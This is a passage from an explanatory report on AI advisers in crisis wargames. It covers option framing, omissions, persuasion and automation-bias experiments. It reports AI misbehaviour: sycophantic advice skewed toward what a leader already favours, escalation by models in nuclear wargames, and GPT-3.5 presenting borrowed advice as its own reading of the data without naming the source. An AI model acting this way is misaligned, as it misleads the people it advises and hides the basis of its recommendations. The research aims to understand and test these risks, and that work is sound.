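List B opens with a face-saving retreat, which lets a government step back and give a reason other than pressure from its opponent. Blue's frigate leaves the scene, but both governments can tell their voters that they did it to save lives. In List A, the only way to step back comes last and the adviser has already called it weakness, so a player who wants to calm things down has to argue for a humiliation instead of a rescue.

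Both lists give the same forecast for keeping the frigate in place, if one assumes that Red either complies or fights. But the option sounds more attractive when described as having a 70 per cent chance of compliance than a 30 per cent chance of a second clash, which psychologists call a framing effect. List A also gives odds for its two forceful options but not for withdrawal, which makes the forceful options look better studied. A cabinet could easily spend ten minutes discussing the difference between 70 and 75 per cent, though it probably means nothing because the odds don't come from repeated trials of this crisis.

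An AI adviser's speed increases its influence on the options players consider. If the cabinet's own staff need 40 minutes to write a list and the model needs 20 seconds, the cabinet will spend those 40 minutes discussing the model's options and will already have a favourite when the staff's list arrives. Omissions are the hardest fault to catch in the model's list, because players have to think of the missing options themselves.

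List A is not far-fetched, given that no model in Payne's nuclear tournament ever chose a concession, though the rules there discouraged it.

Some evidence suggests that AI can shift people's opinions just by helping them write. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports a study in *Science Advances* in which about 2,500 people consulted AI while writing about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had biased the AI, and the writers' views moved towards its position. Similar suggestions shown as fixed text had less effect. Warning people about the bias, before or afterwards, did not help.

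### Human and AI councils in the Taiwan Strait

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game in which people and GPT-4 separately produced options for the same crisis. In December 2023, George Mason University's National Security Institute and Mercatus Center set up two versions of the US National Security Council's Deputies Committee, a group of second-ranking officials who prepare recommendations for the president and the president's senior advisers. Nine people sat on one committee, including a former ambassador, a former Pentagon official for East Asia and several lawyers who had held national security posts. GPT-4, with no special training, played all nine members of the other committee and knew them only by job title. Staff of the institute played China and responded to each committee separately.

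The scenario, adapted from one developed at Stanford's Hoover Institution, begins in 2026 with an American destroyer broken down near the Taiwan Strait. Chinese coastguard vessels surround it and fire on a helicopter that tries to help. In the second turn, China moves to block trade routes and Taiwan suffers cyberattacks. In the third, China announces an embargo on $145 billion of electronics, a laser disables an American satellite, and Chinese troops gather near Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of small Taiwanese-held islands near the mainland. Each turn lasted about 40 minutes, with 30 for discussion.

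Jaffer and Jones found that GPT-4 suggested a wider range of options than the human committee, which concentrated on what it considered most urgent. GPT-4 suggested plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid, a public communications strategy and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the committee had considered. GPT-4's lists were not much longer. The published record shows seven items from the committee in every turn, and eight, eight and eleven from GPT-4. But its items were vaguer. The committee proposed cutting a major Chinese bank off from SWIFT, the international payments network, while GPT-4 proposed to "increase diplomatic pressure".

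In the debrief, the human players said that if staff or an AI assistant had suggested the extra options, they would probably have considered them and often adopted them. This is the game's best evidence that an AI adviser could be useful, but it is only the players' view of what they would have done, because GPT-4 never advised the human committee.

GPT-4's lists also had a serious gap, because the model never suggested using the US Navy to keep the strait open. The human players remembered the "Tanker War" of the 1980s, a confrontation between the United States and Iran, and proposed that the Navy put merchant ships under the American flag and escort them through the strait. A committee working only from GPT-4's lists might have missed this option and spent its half-hour on others, such as evacuation plans and space debris. GPT-4 also kept the protection of American service members as its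 top priority even after the destroyer was moving again, while the human players turned to wider aims. The survey form listed that goal first, so the model may simply have kept the order it received, though nobody tested this.

#### Which side escalated

The human committee was more aggressive than GPT-4. It authorised lethal force, if necessary, to reach the destroyer, ordered a cyber operation against Chinese jamming, imposed sweeping sanctions and warned that it would treat an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. GPT-4 mostly recommended defensive measures and talks. China's players nevertheless backed down against the human committee, while against GPT-4 they invaded Kinmen and Matsu and prepared to invade Taiwan. In the last turn GPT-4 recommended preparing a rapid response near the islands, which the committee had decided not to defend, but this came too late to change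 the Chinese players' impression of GPT-4.

A cautious adviser could therefore lead to a worse outcome than an aggressive one if the adversary interprets caution as a lack of will. This risk is separate from the models' own escalation, which dominates the experiments without people. However, the George Mason game is weak evidence for how often this would happen. Each of the two committees played only once. The China team was exposed to some of the human committee's conversations, so it may have learned directly how determined those players were, but it could not observe GPT-4 in the same way. The China team's members were also Americans imagining how Beijing would respond to threats, and a real Chinese government might have responded with force.

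GPT-4 was also unreliable. In the first turn, it ranked the goals of only four of its nine officials, and the staff did not ask again because they wanted to keep the game realistic. Newer models would probably rank the goals of all nine. But a better model would not remove the problem of the missing escorts, because gaps can be harder to notice in a longer, more fluent list.

### An AI adviser at the table

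*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, in which technology and regional experts worked through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They considered how people might use a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military courses of action and explain their likely consequences. The exercise had no working AI system or comparison group, so it produced informed expectations about AI advice, not measurements of its effects.

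The experts thought that AI might slow a decision down. When the organisers offered them the assistant, they immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. It gave them one more source of advice to assess before they could trust it. Careful people may spend the time saved by a list that arrives in 20 seconds on checking it, which is some reassurance to anyone worried about the speed. But the experts were in a workshop, and a cabinet with six hours before the next ships arrive may skip the checking.

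Chivvis and Kavanagh expect that AI could either reduce or worsen groupthink, in which members of a group converge on one view and stop testing it. An assistant that offers unusual ideou or attacks the preferred plan could break up a premature consensus. It could also weaken anchoring, the tendency to fix on whichever option comes first, by widening the range of options. But if the group thinks too highly of the system, everybody may converge on its view, a collective form of automation bias. One expert compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table. A junior analyst who would challenge a colleague might not challenge an adviser of that stature. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the outcome to depend heavily on how much the group has trained and worked with the system.

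Which department owns the adviser could also affect the options it presents, because a system reflects its developers' assumptions. The Defense Department has more money than the State Department to build a good one. In the strait scenario, the navy chief consulted the AI. A foreign minister's system, given the same facts, might have put the joint search first.

The exercise also gave reasons to doubt that AI would help leaders see a crisis more clearly. The experts considered a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president, which could create public pressure for a tougher response before anyone disproved it. They found China's intentions harder to read when an AI might have been making China's decisions.

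### Advice that agrees with the leader

The adviser's list depends on the facts of the crisis, but it can also depend on who is asking. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with, flatter or validate their users too readily. In a wargame, a sycophantic adviser skews its advice towards what the leader already favours. A prime minister who types "I think we should stand firm, what are our options?" may get List A, while a colleague who types "I'm worried about where this is going" may get List B.

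People usually flatter leaders for a purpose, and colleagues learn who does it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) traces flattery by AI to training data and objectives that favour agreement over criticism, and notes that this flattery can change rapidly within one conversation. A cabinet therefore cannot discount an AI's flattery as it would an ambitious deputy's.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how a sycophantic AI affects people discussing personal disputes. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, even brief conversations with such an AI made people more certain that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship and more trusting of the AI. International crises resemble these disputes in one way, since each side tends to think that the other should apologise. But the experiments compared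 a flattering AI with one set up not to flatter, so they do not show that people with a flattering adviser do worse than people with no adviser.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 American participants ten decisions each from a set of thirty, mostly about money, risk, fairness and forecasting. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an AI for a few minutes or chose straight away. The AI was sycophantic, as 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet talking to it moved people away from that leaning, and the gap between those who had started on opposite sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the AI to flatter more, this effect weakened, but people still did not end up further apart than those who had talked to nobody. Of 249 researchers asked to predict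 the results, 82 per cent had expected the AI to push people further in the direction they already favoured.

This is probably because even a flattering answer contains a few points the person had not thought of. If the same is true of cabinets, the options an adviser leaves out may matter more than its tone. For example, a list that flatters the prime minister but includes the joint search may then be less dangerous than a neutral list that omits it.

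#### A consultant for a failing business

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tests whether a model in an advisory role will back a leader's bad plan. The experiment concerns business investment, not war. Its subject is "escalation of commitment", the habit of putting more money into a failing project because one has already spent so much on it. The term does not refer to military escalation, although governments at war can make the same mistake.

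OpenAI's o4-mini played a consultant to a company's financial vice-president, who had invested $10 million in one of two divisions and now had $20 million more to allocate. In 500 trials, the division had done badly but the vice-president still wanted to reinvest in it. The model never supported this. Taken alone, this result suggests that the model was not sycophantic.

The other results make the zero harder to interpret. Barkett and colleagues sometimes use "support" to mean support for the vice-president's plan and sometimes to mean support for staying with the original division. The zero is the same under both readings. Under the first, though, in 437 of 500 trials the model also refused to back a sensible plan to leave the failing division, which would make it contrary rather than wise. Under the second, it advised staying with the failing division in 63 of the 500 trials, which is much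 less strange.

Changing the same model's role had a large effect. Barkett and colleagues told it that it was a vice-president who had championed a declining division for more than two decades, held stock options tied to that division, was going through a divorce and had a child's tuition to pay. It then gave the division an average of 69 per cent of a $50 million budget. Wargame designers often give models characters in a similar way. An AI adviser cast as the admiral who wrote a plan might defend it, but the evidence comes from one model in a business exercise, so it is only a reason for designers to check.

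### How far AI can move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can change minds. Its four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations, compared AI models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. On British policy issues, AI moved people's views 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. In a separate test, each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a chat about a neutral topic, while talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

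Hackenburg and colleagues traced most of this advantage to quantity. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, whether or not the claims were true, and people mostly could not tell which were false. This suggests that in a wargame, a long briefing on every option, delivered at once, may persuade players simply because it contains so much.

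When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This drop matters little for a decision that players make ten minutes after reading the advice, but it matters more for what they remember about the crisis a year later.

Persuasion is much weaker when nobody has asked for it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against the participant's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone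 into such a conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) makes the related argument that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the outside world.

This objection is weaker in a wargame, where players consult an adviser whose job is to recommend something. The one-point result still counts against the view that a subtle slant in the wording will decide a crisis. It is less relevant to omissions, because an adviser that leaves out the joint search can influence the decision without changing anyone's opinion of that option.

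#### Advice that changes nothing, and advice that does

Advice may also change people's opinions without changing their choices. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The AI affirmed what they wanted to do in 87 per cent of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47 per cent. But average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With about 150 people in each group, the study may have been too small to detect an effect of a few pounds.

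The AI's advice barely reflected its own choices. When the researchers asked it directly what it would do, it gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 trials. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think it adapted to the person it was talking to. A model that launches nuclear strikes when it plays a state by itself in a wargame might give a cautious prime minister cautious advice, so researchers need to test advisers in conversation with people.

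An experiment on household budgets had a different result. For *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk to an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances. The AI generally recommended spending less. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but didn't much change their uncertainty or their understanding of economics. Gorodnichenko and Heil suggest that many households know what to expect but not how to respond.

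That may explain why the donation advice had so little effect. Most people already know how they feel about giving money away. A cabinet in a fast crisis is more like the households, since it may understand that Red's ships are coming and still have no idea what to do. Advice would have the most influence in that position, because it would supply the options.

### From survey participants to expert teams

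Nearly all of these experiments used members of online panels who decided alone, for little or no money, and often on subjects they had no reason to study. Expertise should offer some protection. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But the more knowledgeable group were still survey participants, so the result doesn't show how much protection an officer would get from 20 years of work on the Taiwan Strait.

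An AI adviser in a wargame would also face different human competition. In the persuasion experiments it competed with strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that its advantage may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts, such as a chief of staff who has worked with a minister for ten years. Much of the advice in a wargame is also spoken, and often only one person reads the AI's answer and summarises it for the others. The others then miss much of the large amount of information that made the AI persuasive, but the person summarising decides which options they hear about.

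Other features of expert teams could increase an AI adviser's influence. Survey participants have no boss, but in a cabinet, the adviser may need to persuade only the prime minister, because others will hesitate to object. If six players are split evenly over sending a second frigate, an adviser that changes one player's mind changes the decision, even though its average effect on the group is small. Teams also work under time pressure, which makes a ready-made list of options more attractive.

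In 2024, Jaffer and Jones proposed a direct test in which two human councils face the same crisis and only one has an AI assistant. A reliable answer would require many pairs of councils. A third group, whose assistant always includes a face-saving retreat among its options, would help separate the effect of having an AI assistant from the effect of the options it lists.

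## When players follow AI advice and when they reject it

A player can be right to follow an AI adviser. If Blue's cabinet sends a frigate because its adviser soundly forecasts that Red will back down, the cabinet has used the adviser well. Players show automation bias only if they follow a forecast that other evidence in front of them contradicts, and algorithm aversion only if they ignore a forecast at least as good as a human's. To show either error, a researcher has to know how good the advice was, and nobody can know that in an invented crisis. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simpler tasks, in which the researcher plants a wrong answer and records how people respond.

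Trusting automation too much or too little has contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people after the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries failed. Established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own judgement instead.

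### How researchers measure deference

The most direct way to measure the effect of AI advice is to have some participants make a decision with it and a control group make the same decision without it. The effect is the difference between the two groups in the share who choose, say, to attack. Other researchers compare the AI with a human adviser who gives the same recommendation. This shows whether people treat a machine differently from a colleague, but it can show no difference even if both advisers mislead people badly. Researchers can also record each person's answer before and after the advice and count the changes.

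Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same people depending on whether they compare AI advice with no advice or with human advice. Suppose a group of officers would never order a certain strike unprompted, but half would order it on an AI's advice and three-quarters on a human analyst's. If the strike is a mistake, comparing the AI-advised officers with a control group that gets no advice would show automation bias. Comparing them with officers advised by the analyst would show a preference for human advice, which researchers may report as algorithm aversion. Some of the apparent disagreement between recent experiments may come from this difference in method.

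Nearly all of this research concerns errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice. People also make errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. These are harder to catch, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their study design could not detect them.

### A false warning about North Korea

*AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's Effective Altruism Forum summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment that tested AI advice on the decision to start a nuclear war. It put 113 people in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false. The participants worked through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch,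 and decide whether to strike first.

The first four crises served as training, and participants learned after each one whether North Korea had launched. A control group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment, which Tao had manipulated but which they believed came from a language model trained on military data. The AI was reliable throughout the training for one of these groups, but for the other it failed once by giving an unreasonably high risk in a quiet situation. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look high-risk, but the AI gave a 67 per cent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

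Among participants whose AI had always been right, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of the control group and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI fail. The AI's assessment was supposed to rest on the same 25 indicators that participants could read for themselves, so it offered no extra information. Tao therefore counts the gap of about 23 percentage points between the first group and the control group as automation bias.

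The percentages come from small groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, of whom 11, 3 and 4 launched, respectively. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 5 to 41 percentage points. The experiment is decent evidence that the advice had an effect, but it measures the size of that effect poorly. More than two-thirds of the people with a flawless adviser still rejected its recommendation to start a nuclear war.

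The exact forecast may have mattered too. Across all five crises, participants tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61 per cent. The AI's forecast of 67 per cent was just above that threshold, so participants who adopted it had a reason to strike. A forecast of 50 per cent might have raised their estimates without producing many launches. But the AI also recommended a strike, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the forecast from that of the recommendation.

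#### What one failure teaches

Tao concludes that seeing the AI fail in training "inoculated" people against automation bias, and recommends that operators of such systems experience failures in simulation. That group launched at almost the same rate as the control group, so the failure clearly reduced the AI's influence, but it is less clear that it improved anyone's judgement. The AI's advice in the final crisis was always bad, so people could resist it either by thinking carefully or by ignoring the AI altogether. Ignoring the last warning would have been algorithm aversion if the warning had been real.

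Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which a failure made people distrust a system more, even when the system was normally very reliable. A better test of inoculation would give people a mix of good and bad advice after the failure and check whether they could tell the two apart.

Tao acknowledges other weaknesses. The experiment was a survey, not a wargame, and 68 per cent of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. Each participant's result depends on a single test crisis. No group had a human adviser, so the experiment cannot rule out that a credible intelligence officer who gave the same 67 per cent would have influenced people just as much. In that case the cause would be ordinary trust in a good track record, and it would matter less that the adviser was a machine.

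Tao also gave the survey to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model ever launched in the last crisis. With advice from an AI that had always been right, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation described the indicators as dangerous and did not mention the advice. In a wargame where one AI system reads another's output, the players' AI adviser could similarly repeat a faulty warning as its own reading of the data, and the players might then mistake one warning for two independent ones.

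### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn studied a much less dramatic decision with far more people, surveying about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary by checking features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had either seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

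After most answers, participants received an adviser's opinion and could change their answer. The adviser was an AI or a human analyst, and either had "extensive testing and training" or was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was correct. Participants in the control condition got no advice and no chance to revise their answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would have changed their answers without advice.

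Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how this rate varied with a person's background in AI, and they found that it rose and then fell as background increased. The table gives the estimated chance of a change after AI advice, from the lowest to the highest level of each kind of background.

| | Lowest | Peak | Highest |
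|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI (hearing or reading about it) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Factual knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

They explain the curve by the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overrate their grasp of it. On this account, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot can judge when to rely on it. The table alone can't establish this, because it counts changed answers, not errors, and changing an answer to follow correct advice is good use of an adviser. But another result supports the explanation. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than created one rose from around half to nearly 70 per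 cent as their background in AI increased.

The other effects were small. When the advice came from an AI, people were 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers in harder rounds, and 1.7 points more likely when the AI was described as well tested. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. A human analyst persuaded more people than an AI when both were described as well tested, but fewer when both were described as still in training.

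The participants' poor performance in practice makes the experiment harder to apply to wargames. On average, they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has little evidence to weigh against the adviser's, so taking the advice can be reasonable. Ministers and officers in a wargame may also be unsure, but they usually have reasons for what they believe.

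### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the nine-country survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture.

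The cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right and this error was impossible. For trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's credentials than the public did. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, but whether the adviser was human made little difference to them.

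Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the gap, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were more sceptical of AI. Slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, whereas the public clearly agreed. But the cadets were also much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice compared with the public's 52 per cent, so skill might also explain some of the gap. The study adjusts for practice scores, which reduces this problem, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. ChatGPT was also released in the three years between the two surveys, so the cadets had more chance to see a fluent AI make mistakes.

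In the same paper, Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at about 45 per cent in both groups. This figure deserves little weight. They count a case as aversion if the AI was right and the participant did not switch, but a participant whose first answer was already right had no reason to switch. They describe the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials matches the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice. Since about half of that advice was correct, nearly nine out of ten trials with correct advice must have been counted as aversion, including many in which the participant and the AI probably agreed. They concede that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

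### Soldiers who prefer human intelligence

Stronger evidence of reluctance comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, which reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants used a close replica of a real decision-support system for choosing targets. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap closed when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky (2026) describes this joint work with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*.

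Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and argues that legal scholars have assumed it without testing it. The result is evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a machine more than a colleague. It doesn't contradict Tao's result, because Shereshevsky compared AI advice with human advice, not with no advice. AI advice could make a person much more likely to approve a strike and still be less persuasive than an officer's advice.

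Features that explain the AI's output promote "more thoughtful evaluations" of its recommendations, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). That would be an improvement if the recommendations are good, but overcoming people's reluctance to follow bad ones makes matters worse. Kahn and colleagues also point to research in which simplistic or demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely. A designer who adds reasons to an adviser's options needs to test those reasons with some wrong options.

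Accounts of actual operations in Gaza seem to contradict the experiments. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* cites testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers that human checks of targets proposed by Lavender, an AI system, took as little as 20 seconds, though it notes that the testimony remains largely unverified. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting on this was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an experiment on individual trust would miss the cause, because officers may approve the system's output when a procedure requires it, whether or not they trust the system.

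### Professionals who meet AI in a crisis

In *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (2025), Christopher Whyte, who studies homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University, tested how security professionals respond to a simulated crisis in which AI was absent, gave human analysts limited help, or visibly shaped events. These participants are closer to the people who play policy wargames than members of the public are. They became wary and less willing to act assertively only when AI was shaping events.

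That caution disappeared in people who believed that AI could fully replace their profession. The VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, says this small group responded recklessly to the AI-based threat. It puts the whole sample at almost 700 American and European professionals, though the paper's abstract describes them as coming from across the United States. Training normally made people more prudent, but it had much less effect on this group. As in the nine-country survey, a sweeping belief about what AI can do went with poor judgement. But participants brought these beliefs to the study, and those who think AI could replace their profession may differ from their colleagues in other ways that make them take risks.

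*Bolts from the blue*, another of Whyte's studies, varied how much authority the AI had. In two large simulations, military and policy professionals had no AI, an AI that supported their decisions, or an AI that could make decisions itself. According to the VCU Wilder School, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as they would in a traditional crisis.

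The two studies suggest that people may be less cautious when an AI only advises, though neither measures how often people accept a wrong recommendation. Professionals stop and ask questions when an AI announces that it will act by itself, but an AI that offers a cabinet three options looks like ordinary staff work, even if the cabinet chooses from its list every time.

### Wargame teams with an AI adviser

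Jaffer and Jones proposed a test in which one human team has an AI adviser and another faces the same crisis without one. A search in December 2026 found no published results from a test of this kind. The closest case it found was a game at the US Army War College on July 18, 2025, which Wilcox and Metcalf describe in *AI Command and Staff* (2026).

A team on a staff course played a game about the Pacific with access to Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using AI, but as soon as they allowed it, the players asked Donovan for solutions. Its plan looked valid but ignored resource limits, and the players took 30 minutes of play to realise this. Even then, one player defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the players' bias towards the AI's advice delayed necessary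 changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

The remark is a clear example of automation bias, since the player knew about the flaw and still cited the AI. But it came from one person, and the rest of the team evidently found the flaw. There was no comparable team without AI, so nobody can tell whether human planners would have made the same mistake or taken as long to find it. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

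They also describe an exercise on July 1, 2025, in which Army strategists in training worked on a response to a Chinese cyberattack. The students' final policy was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they didn't defer to it on the use of force. But neither the students nor the AI mentioned Taiwan, which the instructor considered a serious gap. This looks like an error of omission, although the students might have missed Taiwan without any AI.

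The US Air Force has run larger trials, but has mainly publicised gains in speed. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes a wargame in Las Vegas in which, according to the Air Force, staff officers with new AI tools made decisions seven times faster. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that in a later trial, AI produced plans up to 90 per cent faster than traditional methods. In that trial, 97 per cent of the best AI system's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of those made by humans, who took about 19 minutes.

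These numbers are a good reason to listen to the AI, but a record this strong also encourages automation bias. An officer who has seen dozens of sound plans in a row has little reason to examine the next one. A useful experiment would put a bad plan among the good ones and count how many officers approve it.

### What should change deference in a wargame

Of the factors that might lead players to follow AI advice, the system's past accuracy has the best support. Tao varied accuracy directly, and a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Tao's participants had only four training rounds, but officers who use the same system for months or years might find a failure hard to believe.

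In a wargame, players may also get a false impression of the adviser's accuracy. Tao's participants learned the true outcome after each crisis, but Blue's cabinet learns only what the umpire decides. If the adviser predicts that Red will back down and the umpire agrees, the adviser appears to have been right, even if a real government would have acted differently. An adviser and an umpire built on the same model may often agree, and players could come to trust the adviser as a result. Players also never see the results of the options they turned down. When feedback arrives several turns late, they may not know which advice to blame. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) examines this problem using a game in which the player commands with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence, and has 30 seconds for each decision.

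Time pressure should raise deference, because checking advice takes time. Horowitz and Kahn regard this as well established in older research and didn't set out to test it. Their harder rounds allowed less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the 3.5-point increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone. Tao gave everyone the same time limit. Seven seconds is also much shorter than the six hours Blue's cabinet has before the patrol ships arrive.

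Two kinds of expertise, knowledge of AI and skill at the task, seem to offer some protection against bad advice. In the aircraft experiments, people who were good at the task relied less on the AI, and cadets followed bad advice less than the public did. But identifying aircraft gives quick and clear feedback, which crisis diplomacy almost never does. A diplomat with 20 years of experience may have strong opinions about Red without being any better at forecasting what it will do. That confidence would protect against bad advice but could just as easily lead the diplomat to reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues also warn that mid-career and senior officers could be more or less prone to these errors than cadets.

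Team discussion could reduce automation bias if members check each other's reasoning, but much might depend on how the team decides. Suppose that each of six players has a 31.4 per cent chance of accepting a false warning, as in Tao's experiment, and that they judge independently. The chance that four or more accept it is about 8 per cent, so a majority vote would stop most of the errors. But the chance that at least one accepts it is about 90 per cent, so somebody will nearly always argue for the strike, citing the AI's forecast. Real players don't judge independently, and they have all read the same advice, so discussion could spread the mistake instead of correcting it.

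How much the vote matters depends on the players' rank. If the prime minister alone makes the decision, the risk returns to 31.4 per cent unless a colleague objects in time. A senior player who distrusts AI could also keep the whole team from using good advice. Participants in Tao's study and the two aircraft studies decided alone, so the results can't show how discussion or rank would change them. Kahn and colleagues suggest team-based laboratory experiments to study the effect of ordering personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants.

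Players also know that nobody will die. This could make them more willing to try the AI's boldest option and less willing to put effort into checking it. Tao expects real decision-makers to be more vigilant because the stakes are higher, but also expects stress and complexity to make it harder for them to think for themselves. Tao doesn't predict which effect would be stronger. The Israeli experiments give some reason to expect more caution in reality, since participants were more reluctant to rely on the AI when a strike would do more harm, even though the strikes were imaginary. But participants in any experiment know that researchers will examine their choices, whereas an officer giving the hundredth routine approval of the week may not expect anyone to review it.

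## AI as the opponent, and beliefs about a rival's AI

Players can reject an adviser's recommendation, but they have to respond to the Red team's moves, which also shape their idea of the adversary. The same is true of human Red teams, but when AI plays Red, the adversary's character depends heavily on instructions that the players may never read.

### From prompt to move

A language model needs no special training to play a country in a wargame. The designers write a prompt that tells the model which state it is playing, the state's goals and which institutions influence its decisions. They can weight the institutions so that, for example, the army counts for more than the foreign ministry. They can also add an escalation penalty, which makes riskier moves less attractive. Each turn, the model reads the latest news and the other side's moves, then returns one national decision, which may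 combine several actions. A human gamemaster usually checks the decision before the players see it.

In this invented example, a model plays Red in the strait scenario, and Blue's frigate has just arrived. Three institutions score each possible move from 0 to 10: the leader (weight 0.5), the navy (0.3) and the foreign ministry (0.2). The penalty is the average of three risks, also scored from 0 to 10: retaliation by Blue, disapproval from Red's main ally, and unrest at home.

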